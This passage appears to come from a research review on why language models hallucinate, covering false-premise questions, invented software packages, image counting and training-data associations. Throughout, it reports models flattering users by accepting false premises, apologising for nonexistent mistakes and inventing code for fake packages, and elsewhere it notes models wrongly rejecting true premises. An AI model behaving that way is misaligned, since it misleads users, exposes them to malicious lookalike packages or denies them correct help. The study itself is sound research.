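The published rates allow a rough check of whether models make more errors on questions with negation than on questions overall. *SYMLoc* counts every adjective, adverb and verb as a modifier. Nearly every question contains one, so the error rate for modifiers should be close to the overall rate. On HaluEval, the rate for negation was lower than the rate for modifiers in four of the five models. On TruthfulQA, it was higher in three and slightly lower in two. These differences provide little evidence that negation raises the error rate in general.

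The high rates may partly reflect the scoring. Gemma-2-9B is unlikely to have got 99 percent of TruthfulQA wrong, and Valjakka and colleagues compared labelling instructions and showed that a strict answer key can lead to acceptable answers being marked wrong.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. All ten rates for Gemma-2-27B are identical in the two studies, although *SYMLoc* describes a much larger set of questions and the smaller Gemma models' rates changed. If the 27B results came from the earlier set, differences between them and the smaller models' new results could reflect the change of questions as well as model size.

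The first study also concludes that negation and exceptions cause fewer problems across different question lengths. But its figures seem to divide the errors by all questions of a given length, including those without a negation or exception. For Gemma-2-2B on HaluEval, the error rate for negation is 70 percent overall but below 9 percent at every length. The rates by length are low mostly because few questions contain a negation.

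A question can also have several features at once, as Lamba and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is "Do we only use 10% of our brains?", to which Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered yes. The question contains a number and at least two words that count as modifiers, so the same error raises the hallucination rate for both features. A simpler explanation for the error is that the claim is a popular myth, which will have appeared many times in the model's training data.

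## What happens when the user's premise is simply false?

The question "Why do we only use 10% of our brains?" assumes a false claim, whereas "Do we only use 10% of our brains?" asks whether it is true. A good answer to the first question corrects the mistake, but language models often elaborate on it instead. They have written documentation for software that doesn't exist and described flowers that aren't in the picture, sometimes after answering a plainer question correctly. Ignorance therefore can't be the only cause. Some models also tend to go along with whatever the user assumes.

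### The same sentence, supposed or believed

If a user asks "Why do we only use 10% of our brains?", the model should reply that we use virtually all of the brain. Explaining what the supposedly idle 90 percent is for would be a factual hallucination, however closely the explanation followed the prompt. If the user instead writes "Suppose that we only use 10% of our brains. Could a surgeon safely remove the rest?", the same claim is a counterfactual premise, and the model should work out what would follow from it.

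When the premise is false, the model typically errs by giving the prompt too much weight, rather than too little as it does with counterfactual premises. Assistants readily repeat a bare false statement, and that becomes a weakness here.

Two early datasets for studying false premises, CREPE and FalseQA, date from 2023. CREPE took its questions from a Reddit forum, and about a quarter of them had a false premise. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21 percent, but most questions clearly don't need correcting.

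### Code for packages that don't exist

For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some name a software package that was never published. Others ask for the mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream of any length with a fixed amount of memory. They also wrote 91 control requests, which differ just enough to be solvable, for example by naming a real package. Seventeen open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters answered all 361 requests.

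The models hallucinated code in 54 percent of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31 percent. The rest were sound, such as those that corrected a misspelled package name. On the controls, the models hallucinated in 5 percent of responses and wrongly refused only once in 1,547. The false premise raised the hallucination rate about tenfold, though nearly any attempt at an impossible task counts as a hallucination.

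In one request, a developer with a deadline wants to read settings from a file using "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly a package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The package does not exist, but DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, usage examples, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the package were real. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

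Outcomes depended more on the request than on the model. Differences between requests explain 34 percent of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explain 15 percent. With 270 requests and only 17 responses to each, requests would appear to explain about 6 percent by chance alone, but they still explain about 30 percent after correcting for this. Every model hallucinated on eleven of the requests, and no model did on ten others. Models hallucinated on 94 percent of requests that named a nonexistent npm package, but on only 14 percent of those that misspelled a real package name.

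Larger models recognised impossible tasks much more often. On these tasks, the hallucination rate was 84 percent for models with up to 7 billion parameters and 32 percent for those with at least 80 billion. For invented packages and features, it fell only from 88 to 61 percent. This difference makes sense if missing knowledge is part of the problem. A model can work out from general principles that a task is impossible, but it can't work out that way whether somebody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite".

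The way a request was introduced also seemed to matter:

| Framing of the request | Number of requests | Hallucination rate (percent) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example for internal documentation | 23 | 64 | 52 to 76 |
| Part of modernising a service | 26 | 63 | 51 to 75 |
| "Here's a task", then an order to write the implementation | 31 | 61 | 51 to 70 |
| A bare command | 30 | 58 | 48 to 68 |
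| "My tech lead asked me to" | 29 | 56 | 47 to 65 |
| "I'm on a deadline" | 24 | 52 | 42 to 62 |
| "Let's pair on this" | 24 | 50 | 38 to 62 |
| "How can I...?", with a call for a minimal working example | 21 | 49 | 38 to 60 |
| "Quick question" | 30 | 44 | 33 to 54 |
| "I'm learning" the programming language | 32 | 43 | 32 to 53 |

Dasu and colleagues conclude that models comply more when a request sounds like settled, routine work than when it sounds like an open question. The gap between the documentation framing and the two framings with the lowest compliance is 21 points, with a margin of error from 8 to 34. Framings that add pressure, through a deadline or a demanding boss, fall in the middle, so pressure doesn't seem to be what matters. The order stayed the same after an adjustment for the type of request, but each request appeared in only one framing. Running all 270 requests in all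 ten framings would be a much better test.

### A supermarket in Chicago

A model may lack the information it needs to recognize that a package is fake. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) ruled out this explanation by giving models the facts they needed to reject the premise. Each prompt contained a brief on the area within walking distance of a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, with figures on its residents, buildings and shops. The prompt also included an instruction to treat the brief as the source of truth and never contradict it. The user asked two ordinary questions, then a third that included a false remark.

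The experiment tested eleven open models, five of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 16 configurations. Each configuration ran through the conversation ten times per city. An answer scored one point for rejecting the remark with evidence from the brief, half a point for hedging or correcting the remark without evidence, and zero for accepting it. The table shows scores as a share of the maximum.

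| City | What the brief shows | The user's false remark | Resistance (percent) | Usual label for accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Four convenience stores and no supermarket | Supermarkets are within an easy walk | 65 | Hallucination |
| Paris | About 26,800 residents per square kilometre | This is one of the city's calmer, lower-density corners | 43 | Hallucination |
| Hanoi | About 40,500 residents per square kilometre | Hardly anyone lives here away from the shops | 14 | Misreading of the brief |

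The labels differ because the false claims seem to come from different places. There is no supermarket in the Chicago brief, so a model that accepts the remark has to add one. In the Hanoi case, models used the brief itself to defend the false remark. They called 7,131 residents a low number, or treated a general caution that commercial districts can have few residents as a statement about this district. Nearly every model failed in the Hanoi case, yet the measured hallucination rate there was close to zero. Under the usual definition, both kinds of answer are faithfulness hallucinations, because both contradict the context.

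A person and a language model each labelled the same 2,203 claims. In 44 cases where an answer endorsed the false remark, the person recorded a misreading, while the model recorded a hallucination.

Some models had already given the correct fact. Llama-3.1-8B answered the first two Chicago questions by saying that the brief listed no supermarket, then accepted the user's supermarkets in eight of ten runs. Gemma-3-12B read the same brief accurately, but in six runs it apologised for a mistake it hadn't made. These failures can't come from a missing fact, and they are good evidence of a tendency to agree.

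That tendency depends more on the model family than on size. Gemma-3-12B scored 4 out of 30, and the newer Gemma-4-12B scored about 23. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 10 without reasoning. Reasoning raised that to 14 but lowered the largest Qwen3 model's score from 20.5 to 17.5.

Perez explains the decline from Chicago to Hanoi by the amount of interpretation required. Noticing that a list contains no supermarket is easier than judging whether a population figure is high. Associations learned in training could produce the same order. The Chicago point lies in an area known from research on neighbourhoods without grocery shops, so those associations support the brief. Hanoi's Old Quarter is famous for shops and tourists, so there they support the user's premise. Attaching the Hanoi figures to an invented city would show how much the Old Quarter's reputation contributes.

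### Describing flowers that aren't there

Models that accept images can check a premise against the image. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked three such models to count the objects in images. For each model, they kept the images it counted correctly, then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the image showed, as in "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three.

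For images with two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count, but they accepted the prompt's false count 20 to 40 percent of the time, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they accepted the false count in up to 80 or 90 percent of cases. The size of the exaggeration hardly mattered, and in one case a model described a picture of nine cats as showing fifty-nine.

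Even when the models counted correctly, they gave the true number a lower probability when it was larger. This uncertainty correlated with whether a model went along with a particular prompt at 0.37 and 0.46 in two models, but at only 0.10 in LLaVA-OneVision. It would be reasonable for a model to defer to the user when unsure whether there are seven birds or eight, but such uncertainty can't explain the fifty-nine cats.

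Rudman and colleagues traced much of the behaviour to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the input to another. They switched off three heads in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other two models. Across the three models, the share of answers that repeated the false number fell from 43–64 percent to 1–10 percent, while the share that gave the true count rose from 31–46 percent to 71–78 percent. Switching off these heads barely reduced accuracy on ordinary counting, and switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect.

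The same heads affected answers about colour, as when the prompt was "Describe the purple banana" and the image showed a yellow one. Turning these heads off cut the share of answers that accepted the wrong colour from 99 to 5 percent in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80 to 20 percent in Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 percent in Janus-Pro. The models seem to copy the colour from the prompt. Co-occurrence in the training data can't explain why they accept a purple banana, because bananas are yellow in nearly everything written about them.

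### How often do newer models push back?

The three image models have about 7 billion parameters each, and Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models. BullshitBench covers many of the commercial assistants of early 2026. Peter Gostev created it, and Arena, which ranks language models, published it. It has 100 nonsensical questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, objects but still engages with it, or answers as if it made sense.

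The rate of clear rejection ranged from 2 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 91 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 78 percent for Qwen 3.5, 48 percent for GPT-5.4, 37 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Extra reasoning often made no difference or lowered the rate. Arena suggests that training in reasoning rewards models for solving whatever they are given, so they spend the extra effort on answering the question rather than checking whether it should be answered.

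Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the three judges, so its lead calls for some caution. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, makes the more basic objection that the score mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a particular style of reply, because the highest marks go to models that refuse to engage. A model that points out the flaw and then tries to help doesn't count as having clearly rejected the question. And since every question is nonsense, a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

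*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a small model that runs on users' own devices invented answers to 69.1 percent of 110 questions with a false premise. The rate for a comparable Llama model was 56.4 percentage points lower. The device model usually failed to refuse questions that it should not answer, but it was not overcautious with ordinary ones, refusing only 0.7 percent of the 150 answerable questions included as a check.

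Prompting or training a model to look for false premises can do more harm than good. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen compared several such methods and found that those that handled false premises better generally handled true ones worse. To find out why, they asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether individual premises were true. It rejected 93 of 100 false premises about cancer, but also 78 of 116 true ones. On simpler facts from a public database, it rejected 277 of 300 false premises and 78 of 300 true ones.

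They then combined the average scores for questions with false premises, $V_F$, and true premises, $V_T$, in proportion to how often people ask each kind:

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T.$$

With these weights, a loss of 0.15 points on ordinary questions cancels a gain of one point on false premises. Plain prompting, with no warning about false premises, scored best. But the formula treats every mistake as equally serious, and wrongly accepting a false premise about cancer may do far more harm than making an unnecessary correction.

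### Agreement or association?

A model that elaborates on a false premise fails to challenge the premise and also produces details to fit it. Co-occurrence in the training data explains the details well, because the package names contain familiar parts and the models filled in what normally accompanies those parts. DeepSeek's answer about "dotenv-vault-lite" gave the commands and options of dotenv, a real and widely used package. For an invented package called "regex_jit", the same model described a technique that "jit" usually stands for.

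Why models accept a false premise is harder to establish. Jung and Gonen (2026) studied this in *PhantomBench* with more than 62,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They built these from pieces of real ones and kept only those with no match in Dolma, the training text of Olmo-7B. Some of their questions asked whether the thing existed, and others assumed that it did. Six widely used open models treated an invented concept as real in 16.2 percent of replies when asked directly whether it existed, and in 33.4 percent when asked what it meant.

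The averages hide large differences between models. These are the percentages of replies that went along with an invented term, from a smaller set of about 1,000:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
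| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |

GPT-OSS accepted only 4.1 percent of the terms when asked directly whether they existed, but 55.0 percent when asked for a date. For at least half of the terms, it apparently gave a date for something whose existence it would have denied. This looks like agreement with the user's premise, but a tendency to say no to any direct question would produce the same gap, and Gemini's rejection of true premises about cancer illustrates that tendency. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how often GPT-OSS denies the existence of real terms.

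A question about dates presupposes that a term exists, just as a question about meaning does, but it rarely misled Llama and Gemini, so a presupposition alone is not enough to mislead every model. Some of the errors about meaning may also be reasonable guesses. For example, levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" could still work out what it would mean. Jung and Gonen count any such explanation as a hallucination.

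They also found evidence that missing knowledge matters. Across models and question types, the rates at which models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated strongly with the rates for rare real concepts (0.755) and much less with the rates for common ones (0.322). If models accepted false premises only because they tend to agree with the user, a concept's familiarity would make little difference.

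In the programming test, 19 percent of the hallucinated responses warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then supplied the code anyway. In these cases the models had evidently detected the problem. Another 66 percent gave no warning, which fits either explanation. These shares are rough, because a person and the judging model agreed on the classification only 67 percent of the time. In medicine, too, Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models such as GPT-4 complied with illogical requests even though they had the knowledge to challenge them.

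Models can learn to agree with users without being rewarded for pleasing them. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) explains the failure to challenge harmful beliefs through pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. In linguistics, accommodation means accepting what a speaker takes for granted so that the conversation can continue. People do this all the time, so a model could learn it from ordinary text during pre-training. The copying of numbers and colours might also start in pre-training. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision use the same underlying language model and share five of their ten most influential heads, which suggests that the copying comes from the language model rather than from image processing.

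Post-training can nevertheless strengthen the habit of going along with a false premise. Nature's *Friendlier LLMs tell users what they want to hear* reports that a model trained to respond warmly is more likely to give incorrect information and reinforce belief in conspiracies. There is no obvious reason for training in warmth to erase facts, so these errors seem to come from agreeing with the user. Post-training may also weaken the habit. Claude's rate of clear rejection on BullshitBench rose from 43 percent for Opus 4.1 to 91 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and Arena takes the Claude models' lead over their rivals as a sign that developers can train models to challenge nonsense. But successive models differ in many ways besides how they respond to users. To find out how much of the habit post-training adds, researchers could give the base and post-trained versions of one model the same requests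 for invented packages, and also ask both versions directly whether those packages and some real ones exist.

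## How does training turn co-occurrence into wrong answers?

When a model documents a nonexistent package using a real package's commands, it is probably combining words that occurred together in its training text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai et al., 2025) develops this idea into a general theory of hallucination, with formulas and a method for finding the words responsible. The theory makes sense of many individual errors, but the paper's experiments test it only weakly. Studies that change the training text give better evidence. They show that a common association can cause hallucinations, but that frequency alone doesn't make a model override its prompt.

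### Elton John or Elvis Crespo?

Olmo-7B's training text has about 3 trillion tokens, more than 400 times its number of weights, so the model can't store every passage. Most prompts also don't appear in that text as whole sequences. The model therefore has to rely on smaller sets of tokens that did occur in training. Sun and colleagues call such a set a subsequence, whose tokens keep their order but can have other tokens between them.

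In the paper's main example, the text describes a successful singer born in New York, and the model has already produced "El" as the start of the name. Elvis Crespo would fit, but Olmo completes the name as Elton John, who was born in England. According to the paper, "successful singer" and "El" are so strongly associated with Elton John that they outweigh "born in New York". Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes the model even more likely to produce Elton John, because he wrote songs for the film. Not having watched a film is hardly evidence of having written its music, so the model seems to respond more to the words here than to the meaning of the sentence.

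### Do associations add up?

Sun and colleagues measure the association between a trigger $\tilde{s}$ in the prompt and a piece of output $\tilde{o}$ as

$$\Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s}) = \log \frac{P(\tilde{o} \mid \tilde{s})}{P(\tilde{o})}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the output when the prompt contains the trigger, and the denominator is its probability across all prompts. A value of zero means the trigger makes no difference. With natural logarithms, 2.3 means the trigger makes the output ten times as likely. This measure extends the one Cheng and colleagues used for stray sentences, such as the sentence about Honda, to sets of tokens with gaps between them.

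The central proposition is that these associations add up. For a prompt $s'$,

$$\log P(\tilde{o} \mid s') = \log P(\tilde{o}) + \sum_{\tilde{s} \text{ in } s'} \Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s}).$$

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can produce the wrong singer. Suppose each name has a probability of 0.01 percent across all prompts, and only three triggers matter.

| Trigger (invented numbers) | Ψ for Elton John | Ψ for Elvis Crespo |
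|---|---|---|
| "successful singer" | 3.9 (50 times as likely) | 1.6 (5 times) |
| "El" | 3.0 (20 times) | 3.0 (20 times) |
| "born in New York" | −0.7 (half as likely) | 1.4 (4 times) |
| Total | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Resulting probability | 5 percent | 4 percent |

The birthplace makes Crespo more likely, but not as likely as Elton John. If the mention of *The Lion King* makes Elton John another ten times as likely, his probability rises to 50 percent while Crespo's stays at 4 percent.

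The proposition holds only if the triggers occur independently, which they can't do when they overlap. "Successful singer" never occurs without "singer", yet the sum includes both. A prompt of ten different tokens contains 1,023 subsequences, most of which share tokens with many others, so the formula counts the same evidence repeatedly. If "singer" alone made Elton John 30 times as likely, including it in the example would raise his probability from 5 to 150 percent.

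Sun and colleagues defend the assumption by proving that a transformer can represent each subsequence almost separately from the rest. But they choose the weights by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training produces such weights. Separate representations also don't make the words themselves occur independently. A looser version of the idea, in which associations add up in the scores for each possible token, is more plausible. A transformer's last step sums these scores and converts them into probabilities that total 100 percent, so the associations could add up without producing impossible results. But then adding the Ψ values would no longer be enough to predict an answer.

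The theory is also so flexible that it can explain almost any wrong answer, including the many errors on fictitious documents that did not match the real-world fact. If the wrong answer has a much stronger association than the right one, the model makes a confident error. If both associations are weak, the answer is a matter of chance, which is how Sun and colleagues explain mistakes about rare facts. To test the theory, one would have to predict from the training text, before seeing the answers, which prompts will produce errors.

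### Why common combinations come first

Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how much the prediction error changes when the weight changes. Sun and colleagues divide the gradient into contributions from each pairing of a subsequence $\tilde{s}$ with a next token $y$. They show that the size of each contribution is at most

$$k \cdot P(\tilde{s}) \cdot \left| \hat{p}(y \mid \tilde{s}) - p(y \mid \tilde{s}) \right|.$$

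Here $k$ depends on the size of the weights, and $P(\tilde{s})$ is the share of training examples that contain the subsequence. The last factor is the gap between the average probability the model gives to $y$ in those examples and how often $y$ actually comes next.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "successful singer" occurs in one training example in 10,000 and the model's probability for the next token is off by 0.1, so the limit is $0.00001k$. If the longer description with the birthplace occurs in one example in 10 million, even an error of 0.9 gives a limit of $0.00000009k$, about 110 times smaller. The model should therefore learn the common association quickly and the rare one slowly, if at all.

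The common association that the model learns is true. For example, Elton John may well be the most likely successful singer whose name starts with "El". The association leads to an error only when the prompt adds a condition that the association doesn't account for.

The argument applies only to a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. It sets an upper limit on how much a combination can influence any one update, so it shows that a rare combination can't have much influence, but not that a common one must. A model could also still learn the rare combination later, as small models eventually did in the random-token experiments.

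### Tracing an error to its trigger

To find out which words caused an error, Sun and colleagues search the prompt for the subsequence with the highest Ψ. Nobody can measure Ψ over every possible prompt, so they generate 512 variants of the original by randomly replacing some tokens with similar ones ("born" might become "died"). They then check which of the remaining original tokens tend to appear with the wrong answer. Even a short prompt has too many subsequences to test, so the search starts with single tokens, keeps the 20 best candidates and extends them one token at a time.

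They tried this on Llama-70B and Olmo-7B, using seven kinds of prompt from HALoGEN, a collection of tasks on which models often hallucinate. A program can check the answers to all seven kinds. For each error, they took a trigger half as long as the original prompt and built 100 new prompts around it, filling the gaps with random tokens or with text from other language models. The reproduction rate is how often the new prompts produced the same wrong output. The table compares their method with the best of the existing methods, which rank tokens by their importance to the answer.

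| Kind of prompt | Llama-70B: new method, best other (percent) | Olmo-7B: new method, best other (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program using Python packages | 47.5, 34.0 | 39.7, 33.5 |
| Give someone's biography | 29.0, 4.9 | 17.3, 1.0 |
| List things that don't exist, such as continents with a "v" in their name | 18.7, 6.1 | 57.6, 28.1 |
| Say whether a number is prime | 70.4, 39.3 | 29.4, 25.3 |
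| Name a US senator from a given state and university | 42.9, 11.1 | 30.1, 13.7 |
| Count things, such as planets with a given letter | 86.8, 58.4 | 75.5, 64.1 |
| Find references that support a claim | 30.1, 14.7 | 48.4, 27.4 |
| Average, with the best single other method | 46.5, 19.8 | 42.5, 27.5 |

The new method did best in every row. However, the others are designed to explain a model's answer to a single prompt, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test of whether the answer recurs in different prompts.

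The rates don't show what share of hallucinations come from such triggers. Sun and colleagues kept only the 100 prompts of each kind whose wrong output recurred most often when they repeated the prompt, then searched for the tokens that best reproduced that output. Errors that appeared intermittently and at random were therefore unlikely to be included in the test.

Some of the reproduced "errors" aren't errors, because the rate measures how often the same words appear, even if they are correct in the new answer. In one case, the prompt asked about planets with the letter "l" in their names, and Llama included Neptune, although no planet's name contains an "l". The trigger words were "planets", "contains" and "letter". One of the new prompts led Llama to list planets with a "t", correctly including Neptune, and another led it to list seven of the eight planets, also including Neptune. Counting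 questions have the highest rates in the table, and even the best other method reproduced the output more than half the time, so it may take little more than the word "planets" to get a model to mention Neptune.

Other triggers contain nearly the whole question. A model answered that 10463 isn't prime and gave its factors as 103 and 101, but their product is 10403, and 10463 is prime. The trigger consisted of the tokens "104", "63" and "prime". The model gave the same false factors when these tokens appeared in a longer sentence, which shows that the mistake is persistent but not which association produced it.

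### A link to the wrong paper

Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a link to a paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and asked for a summary. GPT-4o instead described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous paper on training neural networks. Most of the link, including the first four digits of its paper number, triggered this answer. GPT-4o still named Adam when a similar link followed a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, and when random tokens replaced the rest of the request.

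Those four digits give the year and month the paper appeared, October 2014, two months before Adam came out. GPT-4o couldn't open the link, so it seems to have guessed a famous paper from about the right time. This is a clear hallucination, and associations from training explain the choice of title well. But the prompt gave no clue to the correct title unless the model had memorised the paper's number. This differs from the New York singer case, where the model neglected a condition it could have used.

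### Do the errors match the training text?

Because Olmo's training text is public, Sun and colleagues could check whether the model's errors follow the co-occurrence counts in that text. For each trigger and wrong output, they calculated the share of documents containing the trigger that also contained the output after it. This share correlated with the reproduction rate at 0.72, so it accounts for about half of the variation in that rate.

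This is the study's best evidence for the theory, but the counts cover only the wrong answers. The theory predicts an error when the wrong answer has a stronger association than the right one. Testing that would require counts for both answers, on prompts that Olmo answered correctly as well as those it got wrong. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between the kinds of prompt. Documents that mention planets and letters will often mention Neptune, while few documents connect a given claim with a particular invented reference.

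A correlation also can't show that the counts caused the errors. Names that often occur together in the training text may be connected in other ways that affect the answer. To test whether the counts are the cause, researchers have to change which names occur together in the training text and retrain the model.

### Surnames and birthplaces

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with 20,000 invented people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and the employer's city. To control how strongly a surname predicted these details, they used the detail assigned to the surname with probability $\rho$ and otherwise chose one at random. This imitates real patterns, such as people whose surnames end in "-kov" often coming from Russia. The training text contained no false statements about anyone.

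They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on biographies of half the people. The models then learned to answer questions about those people and to reply "I don't know" to questions about the other half. As $\rho$ rose, the models gave that reply less often when asked about the other half, and larger models did no better than small ones.

This is direct evidence that co-occurrence can cause hallucinations, because only the link between surnames and details changed. The surname was enough to produce an answer even when the full name was new. This result resembles the case of the singer, where a common part of the description outweighs the part that identifies the person.

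The models also answered fewer questions correctly about people whose details they had learned. This seems odd because, at $\rho = 0.9$, guessing from the surname would be right more than nine times in ten on the details the surname predicts. The models had probably become worse at distinguishing these people from unfamiliar ones, so they replied "I don't know" to questions about them too. If so, this loss of accuracy came from misplaced refusals rather than invented answers.

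Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, using short factual questions. They measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names occurred together more often, the models gave higher confidence ratings and repeated their answers more consistently over ten attempts, even when the answers were wrong. Such errors would be hard to catch from a model's stated confidence. The study did not change the models' training text, however, so this result is again only a correlation.

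### Opposite words, same answer

The form of a sentence, as well as the names in it, can help trigger an answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answers "France" when asked "Where is Paris undefined?" They further trained three OLMo-2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, using a different sentence pattern for each subject area. Then they changed the wording and counted how often the models still gave the answer from training.

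| Wording of the prompt | 1B model (percent) | 7B model (percent) | 13B model (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Key words replaced with their opposites | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Same meaning, different sentence pattern | 53 | 75 | 84 |
| Sentence pattern from another subject area | 42 | 51 | 40 |
| Random words with the same grammar | 24 | 22 | 13 |

Replacing key words with their opposites had almost no effect on how often the models gave the same answer, although they should no longer have given it. Switching to a grammatical pattern from another subject area roughly halved that rate, even with the facts unchanged. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had linked grammar to subject area, and that this link can override meaning.

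The last row, however, suggests that grammar alone is not enough, since random words in the same pattern seldom produced the answer. The prompts with opposites still contained the subject's name and most of the original words. If these familiar tokens together outweigh one changed word, as the theory of Sun and colleagues suggests, that would explain both results. Training a second model on the same facts, but with the patterns mixed across areas, would show how much of the drop in the fourth row comes from the link between pattern and area.

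The variety of examples a model sees of a fact also matters, not just their number. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on repeated copies of one statement of a fact with training on varied examples of it. Models trained on repetition could recall the fact and recognise it in other words, but they were worse than models trained on varied examples at applying it, combining it with another fact or answering a counterfactual question about it. More repetition didn't consistently help. Co-occurrence counts don't reflect this difference in training, so they are a poor guide to whether a model can reason from what it has memorised.

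### One false detail in a hundred

None of these experiments contains a true context-memory conflict, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) created such conflicts in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, varying the training text in several ways. They then tested the models with prompts that contained a biography with altered details, followed by a question about the person.

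| Training text | Answer when the prompt contradicts memory |
|---|---|
| Each document describes a person once | The memorised detail, because the model never learns to use the prompt |
| Each document describes a person twice, consistently | The prompt's detail, even when the model has memorised the real one well |
| The same, but with 1 percent of the details in the first description false | The prompt's detail early in training, the memorised one later |
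| The same, with some people far more common than others | The memorised detail for common people, the prompt's for rare ones |

The second row is hard to reconcile with a simple co-occurrence theory. These models had memorised the facts almost perfectly, giving the right token a probability of 99.8 percent when nothing in the prompt conflicted with it. When the prompt did conflict, they followed the prompt. In every training document, the second description of a person matched the first, so the models learned that copying the first was the safest way to predict the second.

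When a few details in the training text were false, copying from the prompt was right only 99 percent of the time, so the model did better to use its memory once that was right more often. Kim and colleagues also compared training on consistent and slightly inconsistent text in which some people appeared far more often than others. For the most common people, the model trained on consistent text gave the memorised detail 19.5 percent of the time and the prompt's detail 69.5 percent. With 1 percent of the details false, it gave the memorised detail 97 percent of the time and the prompt's less than 2 percent. The names and facts occurred together almost equally often in both training texts, so co-occurrence can't explain the difference.

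Training therefore affects both how well a model recalls a fact and how far it relies on a prompt that contradicts that fact. Repeating a fact in the training data strengthens recall, but to learn to discount the prompt, the model also needs examples in which earlier text was wrong. Ordinary web text provides these because it contains plenty of mistakes and contradictions. A model that learns from it to discount unlikely statements will often be right, but it will answer wrongly when the user wants it to accept a counterfactual premise.

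When every person was equally common in the training data, the models gradually became worse at using the prompt, even for people who had never occurred in training. By the end of training, they could correctly retrieve a new person's details from the prompt only 31.5 percent of the time. Making some people common and most people rare raised this to 84 percent, presumably because the models kept encountering people they hadn't memorised and still had to use the text. With 10 percent of the details false, both rates were lower, at 14.1 and 57.4 percent.

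The best balance came from a distribution in which the second most common person appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The models again lost much of their ability to use the prompt when the distribution was much flatter, and they failed to memorise most people when it was much steeper, because most then appeared too rarely. An earlier study of classification tasks, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), found that the same distribution worked best. But its flat distribution favoured learning from the prompt, probably because every class in it was rare, whereas each person appeared often enough in Kim and colleagues' data for the model to memorise the details.

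The models in these experiments are tiny, and the results depend on how much they can store. With 100,000 or 200,000 people instead of 50,000, the same model never memorised the details reliably and kept relying on the prompt. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for models trained on trillions of tokens.

### From base models to assistants

Kim and colleagues looked for the same sequence in Pythia by giving prompts with false capital cities to copies of the models saved at many stages of training, which Pythia's developers had published. The 6.9-billion-parameter model first learned to use the capital in the prompt and only later to recall the real one. It then began to rely more on memory. Larger Pythia models shifted further towards memory, and Olmo-7B developed in a similar way. These results agree with the small-scale experiments, although many things change during training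 besides the number of contradictions a model has seen.

The results also suggest that a country's frequency may make no difference in some models because they follow the prompt however well they know the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues proposed instead that Qwen3 had seen even rare countries often enough to remember them well. But good memory alone should have produced more real capitals, and Qwen3-14B gave hardly any in the main test. It behaves more like the small models trained on consistent text, which followed the prompt even when they knew the fact well. It hadn't forgotten the facts, since it nearly always gave the real capital after "Of course".

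Post-training can reverse a preference for memory. Kim and colleagues compared two base models with versions trained further on Tulu, a collection of instructions and good responses:

| Model | Real capital: before, after (percent) | Capital in the prompt: before, after (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8, 18.3 | 5.3, 77.7 |
| Olmo-7B | 55.1, 21.4 | 38.9, 71.6 |

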